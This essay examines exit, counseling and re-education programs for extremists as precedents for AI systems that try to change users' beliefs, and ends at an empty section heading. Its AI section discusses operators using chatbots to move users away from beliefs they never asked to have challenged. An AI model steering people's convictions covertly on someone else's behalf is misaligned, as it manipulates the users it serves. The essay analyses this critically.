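# Deradicalization and Re-education Programs as Precedents for AI That Corrects People's Beliefs

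## What the programs are and why they are compared with AI

Deradicalization and re-education programs try to change beliefs that a government or charity considers dangerous, or at least how people act on them. They range from hotlines that neo-Nazis call voluntarily to detention camps where inmates chant slogans before meals. They are compared with AI because AI systems can now argue with very many people at once about their beliefs, in ordinary conversation and at little cost. The programs do quite different things, and how useful each one is as a precedent for AI depends on what it does.

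Exit programs help people who have already begun to want to leave an extremist movement. The person has to make contact, which Wichmann (2022) describes as the first check of motivation. VOA's *When Neo-Nazis Have Doubts, There's a Way Out* recounts how Felix Benneckenstein, a young songwriter on the German far right, came to do so. Fellow neo-Nazis attacked a friend of his, and a few months later he was in jail, where he found it hard to ignore doubts he had put off for years. He and his girlfriend called the organization EXIT-Germany and left the movement. He later took such calls himself. In CBS News' *Ex-neo-Nazis man hotline for those who want out*, he explained that some callers want to get out quickly and quietly, while others want to go through the whole ideology first. States run such programs too. Germany's domestic intelligence service, the BfV, keeps a hotline open day and night,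 and its *Exit programme for right-wing extremists* offers callers a confidential conversation without obligation.

A prisoner in Saudi Arabia's program for Islamist militants has made no such call. According to Suedfeld, Grunert and Morrison in *Deradicalization in history and psychology*, religious figures discuss Islam and the interpretation of the Qur'an with him, and psychologists and psychiatrists also take part. The staff assume that he still believes in the cause. Andrew Silke, a criminologist, explains in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Disengagement or Deradicalization* that programs of this type, in Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Indonesia and Yemen, try to convince the prisoner that his beliefs are mistaken. In the better-regarded ones, those who finish move to easier prison conditions, go home early or get help with work and housing. A counseling program, then, uses dialogue, mentoring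 and practical support to try to change the beliefs or commitments of people whom someone else has selected.

Re-education is a compulsory program, usually in detention, in which release or good treatment depends on showing changed political or religious beliefs. Guards can observe what detainees say, but not whether they believe it. Dawn's *'Thank the Party!' China tries to brainwash Muslims in internment camps* (2018) describes the detention of Omir Bekali, a Kazakh Muslim, in a camp in far western China. Each day, he and the other detainees had to renounce their Islamic beliefs, criticize themselves and the people they loved, and thank the Communist Party. When Bekali refused, the staff made him stand at a wall for five hours at a time. A week later they put him in solitary confinement and withheld food for 24 hours. After 20 days he wanted to kill himself. The China Project's *China’s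 ‘re-education camps’ for Muslims expand, echo Cultural Revolution* (2018) reported that detainees had to thank the party, the motherland and President Xi before meals, and that in study sessions they repeatedly vowed to oppose extremism, separatism and terrorism.

In practice, the three kinds of program overlap. *Security and Cooperation* (2026), a German policy paper on right-wing extremism, calls for outreach to people who are ready to use violence and have shown no wish to quit. When an exit worker approaches someone who never contacted the service, the service is closer to counseling for that person. Counseling becomes more like re-education the more a prisoner's release depends on what he professes.

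### Changing beliefs and changing behavior

Much of the field relies on a distinction between disengagement and deradicalization, which the terrorism researcher John Horgan set out in a talk at the Wilson Center. Disengagement means that a person leaves a group or stops using violence, whatever they still believe, while deradicalization means that they give up the ideas that justified extremism or violence.

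Silke illustrates the gap with soldiers. When he wrote, some 80,000 people left the US military each year, nearly all by choice. They had disengaged, but most still thought well of the military and their former comrades. Speaking about terrorism, an inmate of a British jail similarly said that the cause was still "a moral cause", though he no longer thought violence was the best way to pursue it. Conversely, *Dissecting Deradicalization* (Baaken, Korn and colleagues, 2020) points out that people who have stopped believing sometimes stay in an extremist group because their friendships there outweigh the reasons for leaving.

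Definitions differ more on how much a person must change to count as deradicalized. *The use of psychological interventions in tertiary prevention programs* defines deradicalization as abandoning an extremist identity and worldview. *Deradicalizing Islamist Extremists* (Boucek, Rabasa and colleagues, 2011) also requires the person to embrace mainstream values. Baaken and colleagues require only that the person no longer reject the model of a democratic society, but they exclude a member who doesn't believe the ideology but stays active in the group. EXIT-Germany does not consider an exit complete until a person who has left the group and given up violence has also critically worked through the old ideology.

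The choice of definition affects how much a program asks of people. Suppose a man abandons violence and the doctrine behind it but remains a fierce opponent of his government, or remains a religious conservative whom his neighbors find backward. He has deradicalized under the narrow definition, but the definition that includes mainstream values also requires him to agree with the majority. That is a far larger demand for a state to make of someone, or for a company to make through a chatbot.

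Researchers also disagree about whether programs should aim to change behavior or belief. Boucek and colleagues argue that a militant who stops fighting for purely practical reasons may take up arms again when circumstances change, and that a change of belief adds a further barrier. Silke argues that violence is behavior, so behavior should come first, and that committed people's convictions are extremely hard to change. Their factual claims are compatible, since deradicalization may be rare but last longer when it happens.

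Suedfeld and colleagues apply to these programs a classification by the psychologist Herbert Kelman. It sorts changes by how they came about, which helps explain why some last longer than others. In compliance, a person changes to obtain a reward or avoid a punishment, and the change can vanish when the rewards and punishments do. In identification, he changes to resemble someone he admires or to fit into an attractive group, and the change may fade along with the attraction. In internalization, he accepts a new view because it fits with the rest of what he thinks, and the change tends to persist. If Bekali had given in and chanted, that would have been compliance. Program staff generally hope for internalization, though Suedfeld and colleagues note that the staff's methods may foster the other two.

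A change in behavior can also lead to a change in belief. A man who thinks armed revolution is morally right, but finds that his life has improved since he gave up violence, feels a discomfort that psychologists call cognitive dissonance. He may relieve it by revising his belief. Disengagement can therefore lead to deradicalization as well as substitute for it.

*The strategic use of deradicalization*, a recap of an article that Mark Dechesne published in 2011, combines these ideas in a model that classifies change by whether it affects belief or behavior and whether it comes from within the person or from outside. This gives four categories, for which the cases above provide examples.

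| | From within | From outside |
|---|---|---|
| **Belief** | A neo-Nazi begins to doubt what he has been singing about | A cleric persuades a prisoner that he has misread his religion |
| **Behavior** | A militant tires of the life and leaves, still loyal to the cause | Prison stops a militant from fighting, or a detainee chants to avoid punishment |

Dechesne treats deradicalization as a change of belief that both sources contribute to, so it spans the whole top row. Benneckenstein's story fits that view. The doubts were his own, but an attack and a jail term brought them to the surface, and other people helped him act on them. It is hard to say how much of the change EXIT-Germany produced, and the same is true of any service whose clients arrive already half persuaded.

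The model puts an honest argument, an offer of early release and a threat of solitary confinement in the same category, because all three come from outside. Knowing that a change came from outside therefore does not settle whether anyone had the right to bring it about.

### AI belief correction

In AI belief correction, a state, company or majority uses an AI system to move people from beliefs it regards as wrong to beliefs it regards as right. In Dechesne's terms, this is an attempt to change people's beliefs from outside.

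Ordinary chatbot use also changes beliefs. Someone who asks whether vaccines contain microchips, and learns that they do not, may change his mind completely, but he chose the question and wanted the answer. In belief correction, somebody else has decided which belief the user should give up, and the conversation serves that purpose whether or not the user shares it. The two conversations could be identical word for word, so a reader may not be able to tell them apart without knowing what the operator told the system to achieve and what the user came for. For example, a man who lays out a conspiracy theory and dares the chatbot to refute it has asked for an argument, while a man who complains about immigrants as he gets help with a job application has not asked for one.

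*It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) notes that language models could by then persuade people about as well as humans can, and that researchers had used them to debunk conspiracy theories. Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* reported in April 2026 that ThroughLine, a startup in New Zealand, was developing a tool for people who show violent extremist tendencies on ChatGPT. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already hired the firm to direct users to crisis helplines when software detects a risk of self-harm, domestic violence or an eating disorder. The new tool would probably combine a specially trained chatbot with referrals to human services, and it had no release date.

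Software would select the users of such a tool by what they typed, without their having phoned anyone, so the arrangement resembles counseling more than an exit program, however helpful the conversation turned out to be. ThroughLine's founder, Elliot Taylor, had not yet decided whether the follow-up would include alerting the authorities about dangerous users. That decision matters because a person who suspects that the police may hear of the conversation is in a very different position from a caller to a confidential hotline, even if the chatbot's arguments are the same.

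It is also unclear where correction begins. The Christchurch Call Foundation, which works with governments and technology companies against extremist content online, recently tested 11 chatbots on conversations about extremist ideas and personal grievances. Mackenzie Rice, an adviser to the foundation, says in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026) that people involved in the work disagreed about when a model should refuse a request or reframe what a user has said. A majority of the human judges was enough to fail a model on a conversation. Reframing a grievance is a step toward changing the user's belief, while declining to endorse it is not, and reasonable judges can disagree about whether a particular reframing goes too far.

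### What a precedent can show

Developers of AI systems can learn from decades of work with extremists instead of repeating the same mistakes. For example, Silke observes that many prisoners are willing to tell the authorities they have seen their errors if this gets them out early. Saying that one's beliefs have changed is weak evidence whenever a benefit depends on it. A platform that restored a suspended account once the user agreed with its chatbot would have the same problem.

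People have also had to work out tests of whether these programs are legitimate. One test is whether a person could refuse to take part, and with what consequences. Another is whether the official definition of extremism is narrow enough to exclude ordinary piety and ordinary opposition. Both tests apply whether a human or an AI tries to change the person's beliefs. Methods of measurement also carry over to AI. Suedfeld and colleagues call for independent assessment of both thought and behavior, over the short and the long term, because known reoffending is too crude a measure by itself. The same demand applies to a developer who reports that users' opinions had shifted by the end of a conversation.

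A judgment about a whole program does not apply to an AI system merely because the two are alike in one respect. The same reasoning fails even between human programs. In 1987 Italy passed a law that gave imprisoned terrorists better conditions if they broke with their organizations, expressed remorse and confessed in full. Like the Saudi program, the scheme operated in prisons and rewarded those who took part. But Silke stresses that the Italian prisoners had made up their minds before they applied, and the law gave them a way to act on that decision. Even if the law worked well, it is not evidence that a cleric can persuade a prisoner who still believes.

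Suedfeld and colleagues consider postwar Germany unlikely to be a useful example now, though writers often cite it as a case of successful deradicalization. Germany had suffered total defeat, and foreign powers occupied it for years and controlled its schools and media. People who conformed were rewarded, and the new political ideas were already familiar from the country's own past. It is also a mistake, then, to cite Germany's success without these conditions, because it is weak evidence about programs that lack them.

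A better way to compare the programs with AI is to ask whether the feature they share, dialogue, is what made the programs work. Silke suspects that practical benefits, not ideological dialogue, played the key role in the more successful programs. If he is right, a chatbot that can offer only dialogue lacks the more effective part of the method. But he inferred this when no thorough evaluation of the programs was publicly available, and he was writing about committed militants in prison. People who believe a conspiracy theory but have never joined any group may respond to argument quite differently.

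The same caution applies to condemning AI belief correction by comparing it to re-education. AI belief correction may resemble re-education in that an authority picks the right answer for people who never asked. But it need not involve locking people up or withholding food, which account for much of what was wrong with Bekali's treatment. If the demand that he disavow his faith was also part of the wrong, a painless and courteous version of that demand might still be wrong in that respect.

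Comparing these programs with AI therefore requires answering three questions. The first is what makes it legitimate to try to change a dissenter's beliefs. A dissenter here is anyone whose beliefs differ from those of the majority or the authorities, whether or not those beliefs are false or dangerous. The second is what counts as success, since people can change their behavior without changing their beliefs, or claim to have changed their beliefs when they have changed neither. The third is which features of the human programs AI belief correction shares. The first two questions need separate answers. A camp that really changed its inmates' convictions would be no more legitimate for having succeeded, and a hotline may be legitimate but accomplish little because hardly anyone calls it.

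## Exit programs: help for people who want to leave

A young Swedish woman whom researchers call Eva had spent four years in a neo-Nazi group when she was put in solitary confinement, facing a serious charge. Daily phone calls, social events and drinking leave members of such groups little time to think, but in the cell she was able to go back over how she had ended up there. When she realized that she wanted to change, she contacted EXIT-Sweden. The anthropologist Tina Wilchen Christensen interviewed her ten years after she left. *Former Right-Wing Extremists' Continued Struggle for Self-transformation After an Exit Program* (Christensen, 2019) describes Eva's path from the cell to a job and a course of study.

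Kent Lindahl, who had left the White Power movement a few years earlier, founded EXIT-Sweden in 1998 at Fryshuset, a youth center in Stockholm. Sweden's National Council for Crime Prevention (Brå) evaluated the program for the government after three years. Brå's *Exit* (2001) describes the program's objective as helping young people who want to leave racist and Nazi groups.

### From the first call to an ordinary life

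EXIT-Sweden's staff divide leaving into five phases, which the Swedish government's 2001 memorandum *Vägen tillbaka* ("The way back") describes in detail. In the first phase, the person still belongs to the group but has begun to doubt. He usually phones to ask what would happen if he left and how the staff could help. The staff talk through the long-term consequences of staying and try to show him that there is a way out.

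In the second phase he leaves the group, which is often chaotic. Former comrades may threaten him, and he loses everyone he knows at once. The staff help him judge how serious the threats are and sometimes help him move to another town, while the authorities may provide welfare payments or a protected identity. In the third phase he has somewhere to live and some income, but nobody calls him and he may be too frightened to go out in the evening. The staff stand in for friends while he looks for work or training.

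Many people realize what they did in the movement only in the fourth phase. They sleep badly, feel anxious and sometimes drink, and many need a psychologist. The fifth phase is a fairly normal life with work or study and perhaps a family, though guilt and the fear of exposure remain. Contact with the program usually lasts seven to twelve months. Daugherty (2019) notes in *Deradicalization and Disengagement* that clients often fall back into earlier phases.

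Eva left gradually. At first she met her coach, Joachim, during the day and her far-right friends in the evening. These friends had stood by her when life was hard and collected her furniture when she had to move. She eventually concluded that she could not change while she stayed friends with them.

At this stage, small practical matters can decide whether someone leaves. The consulting firm Ramboll evaluated the program for Sweden's Center against Violent Extremism in *Utvärdering av Exit* (2020). Former clients told interviewers that they had received a call or an appointment within about a week, and several thought a longer wait might have changed their minds. Some were so afraid of their old group that they refused to visit the office, so the coaches met them elsewhere.

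EXIT-Germany's clients tend to have spent many years in the movement and held high positions in it, so safety is a larger part of the work. The organization's *Aims* mentions moves within Germany or abroad, changes of identity and police protection, as well as contacts with employers and psychologists. The organization gives clients no money and does not shield them from prosecution.

### Mentors who used to be members

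EXIT-Sweden built its method around coaches who had been on the far right. People who leave often distrust the authorities, and the Swedish government's working group thought that in most cases a program would have no credibility with them unless their contact person had also left the movement. A former member also shows that leaving is possible. According to Christensen, coach and client may spend months on sports and other activities before they trust each other. The coach then draws on his own life. For example, he might use an argument with his girlfriend over the cleaning to explain compromise.

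Joachim asked Eva questions, while the social workers she was used to told her what was wrong with her. When she described something she and her friends had done, he asked for more until she had described the circumstances and consequences herself. This technique, motivational interviewing, leaves clients to draw their own conclusions. Eva was often furious with Joachim afterward, though never in his presence. She found criticism much harder to dismiss when she had put it into words herself.

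The questions were not neutral. Joachim did not confirm her views, and he gradually gave her information that supported different ones. This is not underhand, because clients know the aim of the conversations. Several of the people Ramboll interviewed said staff had been open from the start about wanting them to leave both the group and its ideas, and that this made them feel safe.

Eva also came to feel that she couldn't let the staff down after all the effort they had put into helping her. In Kelman's terms this is identification, but ten years later she had not returned to her old convictions, which suggests that she had internalized the new ones by then. A chatbot could copy much of Joachim's questioning and would be available at any hour, but it was never part of the movement and cannot take people bowling, as the Swedish coaches do.

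Employing former members has also gone wrong. In 2002 Lindahl lost control of EXIT-Sweden's finances after money disappeared, and had to pay back 60,000 kronor. In 2010 a Polish court convicted Anders Högström, who had helped lead a sister program in Motala, for the theft of the "Arbeit macht frei" sign from Auschwitz. Daugherty, who recounts both cases, adds that a coach may relapse or have moved less far from extremism than the client. By 2020 only one of EXIT-Sweden's three client coaches had a far-right past.

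### How the programs deal with ideology

Costa, Liberado and colleagues interviewed practitioners from 14 exit programs in seven European countries for *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2021) and found that the role of ideology differed considerably among the programs. It also differs between the two charities and the BfV's state program.

| | EXIT-Sweden | EXIT-Germany | BfV |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who runs it** | A charity at a youth center | A charity | A state intelligence service, since April 2001 |
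| **Main help** | Mentoring, shared activities, help with housing and job applications | Safety, relocation, contacts with employers and psychologists | A personal exit plan, long-term support, referrals for debt, addiction and mental illness |
| **How it treats old beliefs** | Questions and new experiences, with little direct argument | Critical review of the person's past and ideology, partly in writing | Review of the person's past and ideology |
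| **When** | Gradually, with a review of the person's time in the movement at the end | Before an exit counts as complete | During the exit process |

According to Daugherty, EXIT-Sweden's staff avoid attacking the ideology because extremist groups drill their members in the counterarguments, so debate only puts them on the defensive. Christensen (2015) gives another reason in *A Question of Participation*. Most people join such groups because they follow a friend or want excitement, protection or something like a family, and they pick up the racist or extreme beliefs once they are inside. If so, refuting the beliefs leaves the original need unmet.

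The Swedish program also addresses clients' beliefs. Eva said the staff challenged her prejudices about immigrants, and that she began to understand what poverty and segregated housing do to people. All the former clients Ramboll interviewed said their radical ways of thinking were gone. The coaches encourage clients to form and defend their own opinions, since members of the movement seldom make their own decisions.

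EXIT-Germany is more direct. Krause, Wagner and Wichmann (2023), in *The Message*, describe conversations in which clients examine why they joined, what they are guilty of and what they believed. In a writing workshop, clients turn this into texts ranging from diary entries to scholarly articles, some of which the organization publishes anonymously. Some former members also speak at schools. People who held prominent roles may have to leave publicly, and the organization thinks that making an exit public helps make it final. Because a public break is hard to take back, it could trap someone who is unsure about leaving, even though it helps someone who is sure.

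The BfV's program resembles EXIT-Germany's on paper, but its callers have to confide in the agency that watches their movement, even if the call is confidential. The BfV offers its services to anyone with nationalist, racist or antisemitic convictions, including people who only go to far-right concerts. This very wide definition of an extremist does less harm here than it would in a program that selected its own participants, because calling is voluntary.

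### What changed and what lasted

Christensen's account of life after exit is based on two months of fieldwork at EXIT-Sweden in 2012. She followed the daily routine in the office, joined two training sessions for staff and conducted 21 interviews with 15 people, 11 of whom were clients. Some had just arrived, while others had been in touch with the program for more than a decade.

Eva's political convictions had changed dramatically, but she still flew into rages over trifles. She had to make herself back off and apologize, and she doubted that this would ever come naturally. On some evenings ordinary life seemed so dull and pointless that she stayed home, because she might slip back into drinking and fighting if she went to a bar. One coach still got sweaty palms when he heard White Power music, 15 years after leaving. Another coach, Jeff, heard two colleagues chatting about the color and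 fit of quilted jackets and told them his first thought was that it takes a really solid baton to hurt someone through one.

Christensen explains these reactions as embodied knowledge. Years in a violent group train a person's attention and reflexes as well as their opinions, and the reflexes remain after the opinions change. The terms "disengagement" and "deradicalization" don't quite cover this. Jeff had left the group and worked to help others leave it, yet a jacket still made him think of a beating. A program that measured only stated beliefs would miss the reactions that Eva feared might draw her back into violence.

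People who left also still had to deal with how others saw their past. Per, who had spent little more than a year in a neo-Nazi group, worried that women he met on a dating site would search for his name and find an old forum post calling him a Nazi leader. He had found no legal way to have it removed. Gunnar, a coach who had belonged to a far-right terrorist organization and then a gang, hesitated to criticize Israel's treatment of Gaza in case people took it for antisemitism. He also asked how a system that sets a standard for what people may think differs from neo-Nazism. Christensen sees two possible readings: Gunnar may have disengaged without deradicalizing, or his past may keep others from accepting an ordinary opinion as ordinary. If the first is right, EXIT-Sweden gave clients a mentor who had not reached the program's goal himself. If the second is right, people who leave have less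 freedom of opinion than their neighbors.

Christensen's research is good evidence about what leaving feels like and which reactions can persist, but weak evidence about how often people change or how much of the change the program causes. She met people through the program, so she was unlikely to meet those who had dropped out. She also relies most on Eva, who was unusually reflective and was looking back over ten years.

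### The claim that 125 of 133 left

In EXIT-Sweden's first three years, from the summer of 1998 to April 2001, 133 people who wanted to leave the White Power movement contacted the program, and 125 of them, or 94 percent, left the movement. Brå's evaluation made this the program's best-known success figure, but the count was EXIT-Sweden's own, according to the Swedish government's summary of the evaluation. Brå interviewed only 14 of the people who had received help, and they considered that help decisive. The claim that those who left had also given up crime and drinking was based only on what they themselves reported.

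Daugherty reports that five of the successful clients had been in the program for less than a month, 30 for one to six months, 50 for seven months to a year, and 15 for longer. These groups add up to 100, and she does not account for the other 25. Sixteen people had already left when they first called, so the program cannot have caused them to leave, though it may have kept them from going back.

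No one knows how many stayed out, either. In 2008 Robert Örell, then the program's assistant director, said that it had served about 600 people and that only two were known to have returned. But Swedish data protection law barred the organization from keeping former clients' addresses, so it had little chance of learning about others. Costa and colleagues also caution that no one can be sure of lasting effects without following people over time.

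By 2020 the program had helped about 850 people but still had no system for following them up. Its staff guessed that the share who leave was about the same as in 2001. Ramboll advised caution because people who call are already motivated and most have left before they call. Without a comparison, a high rate of leaving among them shows little about what the program adds. Several former clients thought that without the program they would have left at the same time but with much more difficulty, and others thought they would have left later. One thought they might have joined another extremist group for companionship.

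These answers suggest a real but modest contribution. Ramboll calculated that the program justifies its budget if about eight people a year leave a year earlier than they otherwise would, and judged that it helps enough people to meet that test. But from 2015 to 2019 it averaged fewer than 15 clients a year. More than half of them would have to leave a year earlier because of the program, which is a lot to expect when most have already left before they call. Whether the program justifies its budget may depend more on how many people it keeps from going back, which nobody has counted.

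### Secrecy and accountability

The Institute of Race Relations (IRR), a British anti-racist organization, criticized exit programs in 2014, when some in Britain wanted to copy them. Its director, Liz Fekete, complained of a "total lack of transparency and accountability". She objected that governments had funded programs with hardly any evaluation, and that past failures had disappeared from the official record. The IRR also argued that staff in Sweden treat young neo-Nazis as people with social and psychological problems, and overlook their politics and racist acts.

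Some of the charges came from an insider, Anita Bjargvide, a social worker who ran the Motala program. She accused EXIT-Sweden of exaggerating the number of people it had helped so that it would get larger grants. The money that went missing in 2002 supports her complaint about poor oversight, but it doesn't prove that the numbers were exaggerated.

The programs have a serious reason for secrecy because former comrades regard people who leave as traitors. Daugherty cites case studies of violence against defectors, and the Swedish government's memorandum describes threats as common, though the IRR also published the view that the danger of leaving is a myth. Krause and colleagues put the safety of former members above everything else and note that many cannot speak publicly. Someone who feared that an evaluator might leak his new address would have good reason not to call a program.

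This justifies hiding who the clients are and where they live, but not the accounts, the complaints or how staff count a success. The IRR's criticism holds up well on this point. An outside auditor can check a sample of cases without publishing names, and both Brå and Ramboll interviewed former clients. Ramboll recommended that exit programs record when each person starts and stops, what help they receive and how far they have moved from their old ideas.

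Its other charges are less convincing as general statements. Brå did criticize EXIT-Sweden's leadership, organization and high staff turnover in 2001. But the complaint about politics hardly fits EXIT-Germany, and Eva's conversations with Joachim suggest that it is too simple even for Sweden. The complaint does point to a real gap, since a program designed around the client's recovery has no obvious place for the people he attacked.

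### Whose wish the program serves

An exit program is distinctive because it serves a wish to change that the client already has. Staff supply the safety, company, practical help and awkward questions he needs to leave. The help ends if he no longer wants to leave. One of Ramboll's interviewees understood from the start that the staff could not support someone who chose to stay.

People can call before they are sure they want to leave. Another client was tired of life in the group but had not decided to leave. The coach noticed these doubts and discussed them until the client saw the tiredness as a sign of having already pulled away, which made the decision easier. In this case the program strengthened the client's wish to leave as well as helping the client act on it. EXIT-Germany also tries to prompt doubts in people who have never called, through public talks by former members and stunts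 such as giving away trick T-shirts at a far-right concert, but those who start to doubt still have to make the call themselves.

People under outside pressure can still genuinely want to leave. The Swedish government's memorandum mentions people who decide to leave because the police have caught them and they expect to go to prison. Eva's doubts formed while she was in a cell. Someone who calls only because of the pressure is a harder case.

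Suppose a man's group has threatened him and he wants protection, but he would go back if the threat disappeared. He and the staff agree that he should get away, but he does not want help revising his beliefs. EXIT-Germany helps only people who are willing to break with their ideology, so he has a strong reason to pretend that he is willing. If the staff then try to change his beliefs, they are counseling a frightened man who may not feel free to refuse.

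A defendant may call an exit program only to impress a judge. EXIT-Germany removes one motive for such calls by refusing to protect clients from prosecution, but a court may still be lenient with someone who appears to have reformed. According to the IRR, groups that support victims in Germany worry that some former neo-Nazis have faked a change of heart to get a shorter sentence or probation, and that others have done so to manipulate the security services, which have their own interest in recruiting paid informants.

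The staff cannot reliably tell such a caller from someone like Eva at the first meeting, since both may be facing a criminal charge. They learn more from what he does once the pressure ends. If he keeps coming after the verdict, or after he has moved somewhere safe, he probably has his own reasons for wanting to leave. If he stops, the program may still have helped him, but it should not count him as having left the movement until it knows he has.

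## Counseling programs: changing beliefs through dialogue and support

Counseling programs begin with people who do not want to change. Many are in custody, and the authorities select them for what they did or planned to do. Exit programs can turn away callers who do not want to change and mostly work with people who already do, but counseling staff have to bring about that wish. Their methods depend on why they think people become militants.

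### Saudi Arabia: clerics, an exam and the family

The Saudi Ministry of the Interior set up its counseling program after a series of deadly attacks in 2003. Boucek (2008), in *Counter-Terrorism from Within*, relied mainly on interviews with officials and visits to the program, so his account largely reflects its managers' view. The ministry invites all detained security offenders to take part, whatever they did. According to Horgan and Braddock (2010), in *Rehabilitating the Terrorists?*, a prisoner learns at the first meeting that he can enter the program and renounce his movement, or face time in prison.

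About 150 clerics, scholars and professors do most of the counseling, and some 50 psychologists, psychiatrists and social scientists assess the prisoners. The committee in charge chooses clerics partly for how they talk. They are supposed to speak to a prisoner as they would to a brother, and those who lecture are unsuitable. Clerics begin by explaining that they do not work for the ministry or the security forces, but the committee that sends them belongs to the ministry, and their impressions influence recommendations about release. At first, many prisoners refused to meet the clerics or shake their hands, and took the visits for another form of interrogation.

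At the first session the cleric mostly listens. He asks what the prisoner did, why he did it and how he ended up in jail. In later sessions the prisoner gives the religious evidence for his views, and the cleric disputes it and then teaches the interpretation that the state approves. Some men recant after a single two-hour session, though Boucek considers them unusual, because they tend to be already looking for a way out. The longer course lasts six weeks and has up to 20 students, two clerics and a social scientist. It covers ten subjects, including the legal rules for jihad, oaths of allegiance, self-esteem and *takfir*, the practice of declaring other Muslims to be unbelievers. The course ends with an exam, and anyone who fails repeats it.

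Students learn that terrorism is wrong, but they also learn the official teaching that only recognized authorities may approve a jihad. This teaching stresses loyalty and obedience to leaders. In *Strategic Counterterrorism, Terrorist Rehabilitation and Community Engagement*, Hussin writes that the scholars also discuss the king's legitimacy. It is unclear whether a man who now rejected all violence but still thought the king illegitimate could pass the program.

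Those who pass may move to a residential center, where they play sports, do art therapy and continue the discussions while staff observe them. The ministry supports prisoners' families during detention, partly to prevent other relatives from radicalizing. It helps graduates find work, housing and transport, and may help them marry. A graduate's family becomes financially and socially responsible if he returns to terrorism. After release, he must check in regularly and stay away from old associates, and officials tell him they will watch him openly and in secret.

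Prisoners who are not persuaded stay in custody, but persuasion does not guarantee release. The authorities do not release men with "blood on their hands" early, convicted prisoners must finish their sentences, and anyone the authorities expect to reoffend stays in custody.

The emphasis on doctrine rests partly on the committee's own research. It studied 639 participants who had not taken part in violence inside the kingdom and found that most knew little about Islam. Many had wanted to become more religious and met extremists while looking for guidance. Officials concluded that proper instruction would fill the gap. But a quarter of these men had criminal records, about half of them for drugs. In a second study, of 60 men involved in violence at home, more than a third came from families with problems and at least a tenth did not practice Islam. Troubled lives could explain these findings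 about as well as bad religious teaching. The studies cannot show which mattered more because they lack figures for similar young men who never joined.

### Singapore: unpaid religious teachers

Singapore's program grew out of public distrust. In December 2001 the Internal Security Department began arresting members of Jemaah Islamiyah, a militant group with ties to al-Qaeda. Kumar Ramakrishna, a security scholar in Singapore, recounts in an article for the Combating Terrorism Center that some Muslims in the country suspected a government plot to discredit Islam. Officials therefore invited two respected, independent religious leaders to talk to the detainees. Both concluded that the group was real and were worried by what its members believed. By April 2003 they had formed the Religious Rehabilitation Group, whose scholars and teachers work without pay. Its members took a diploma course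 in counseling and prepared a manual on Jemaah Islamiyah's doctrines, and sessions began a year later.

The participants are people the government has detained under the Internal Security Act, which allows detention without trial. The government generally requires them to accept counseling. Typically, a religious counselor, a case officer and a government psychologist work with each detainee. The counselor discusses only religion, but the case officer tells the counselor about the detainee's circumstances and state of mind.

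The counselors set out to refute five ideas: that Muslims must hate non-Muslims and keep apart from them, that jihad means only endless war on unbelievers, that an oath to the group's leaders can never be broken, that suicide attacks lead to paradise, and that a Muslim can live an authentic faith only in an Islamic state. Such doctrines can matter in practice. For example, a man who thinks that breaking his oath is a grave sin may feel unable to leave the group even if he has tired of it.

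Detainees at first called the counselors hypocrites and "puppets of the government". Some were also angry about a ban on headscarves in state schools and about Singapore's closeness to the United States. Counselors could not change either policy, and they could not resolve a complaint about foreign policy by teaching a better reading of the Qur'an. A separate aftercare group helped the detainees' families by finding jobs for wives, arranging school fee waivers and teaching some women to read utility bills. Wives could also have religious counseling, but it was voluntary.

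Members who had sworn the oath mainly to please friends began to change within six months to a year. Ibrahim Maidin, the group's spiritual leader in Singapore, and others with more than a decade in the movement apparently did not. The government can renew a detention order repeatedly, so a detainee who is never persuaded may be held for many years. Released detainees face restrictions on their movements and more compulsory counseling.

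Singapore has since used this method with detainees who radicalized themselves. In a speech at the *14th Religious Rehabilitation Group (RRG) Retreat*, K. Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, said that the country had released only a quarter of them and that their psychological and social problems were more complex. One possible reason is that members of Jemaah Islamiyah had trusted a teacher whom a better-qualified one could replace, while someone who assembled his beliefs alone online may have no such teacher. Such a person is also closer to the kind of user an AI system would be likely to have.

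### England and Wales: identity before doctrine

The prison and probation service in England and Wales piloted a different approach, the Healthy Identity Intervention, in 2010 and 2011. Its staff had first worked through individual cases, and *Intervening with Extremist Offenders* (Dean, Lloyd and colleagues, 2018) describes two routes that those cases followed. The intervention is meant for people on the first route, who commit themselves to a group step by step because they want to gain status, find a purpose or put right an injustice, until being an extremist crowds out the rest of their identity. People on the second route already have a criminal history and join for profit or for the violence, with little attachment to the cause.

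Anyone convicted of a terrorist or terrorism-connected offense is eligible for the Healthy Identity Intervention (HII), but staff recommend it only if psychological and social factors that it can address contributed to the offense. Taking part is voluntary. Specially trained psychologists and probation officers deliver the program one to one, in prison or under supervision after release. According to Keane, Parkinson and colleagues (2023), in *The Healthy Identity Intervention (HII)*, the program does not focus on ideology or aim to re-educate anyone in a doctrine.

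The facilitator and the participant examine what he got from the group, whether it kept its promises and whether he likes the person he became in it. If a man joined to defend Muslims abroad, the facilitator might ask whether attacking strangers at home would protect anyone there, and what else he could do to help. Dean (2012), in *Intervening Effectively with Terrorist Offenders*, explains that facilitators invite the participant to consider other views alongside a belief and to ask how well it fits his other values. They do not attack the belief directly, even if it supports terrorist violence. The participant also practices coping with strong emotions and plans how to pursue his goals within the law.

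Dean thought that many people devoted to a political cause might never give it up entirely but could still decide to stop offending. He believed the service existed to prevent crime, not "to police thought". A participant can therefore succeed while keeping most of his political beliefs. If he declines to take part or finishes unmoved, he continues serving his sentence. But the facilitator writes a report at the end and staff usually reassess his risk, so what he says may affect how officials treat him.

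The service also developed a course on doctrine, Al-Furqan, for Islamist offenders. The course puts 20 scriptural texts about violence back into their original context and looks at periods when Muslims lived peacefully with people of other faiths. In the Healthy Identity pilot, participants strongly supported adding religious or political discussion for people who had justified their offenses on religious grounds, and Dean and colleagues recommended it.

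### Aarhus: a mentor outside prison

Denmark's best-known program, run jointly by the police and the city government in Aarhus, works mostly with people who are not in custody. A parent, teacher or social worker who is worried about someone can contact the program, and if staff share the concern, they may offer that person a mentor. The mentor helps with school, work and family conflicts and discusses the person's beliefs with him, but does not require him to give up lawful religious or political convictions. Someone who declines a mentor is not detained for it, though the police can still investigate him if they suspect a crime.

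Hellman (2026), in *Navigating Pathways Toward Deradicalization and Rehabilitation*, compares Denmark with Saudi Arabia and concludes that both countries had notable success by focusing less on changing ideology and more on helping people rejoin a community. That describes Aarhus well, and it fits the Saudi program's aftercare, but it hardly fits that program's six weeks of religious instruction and an exam.

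### Three theories of why counseling changes people

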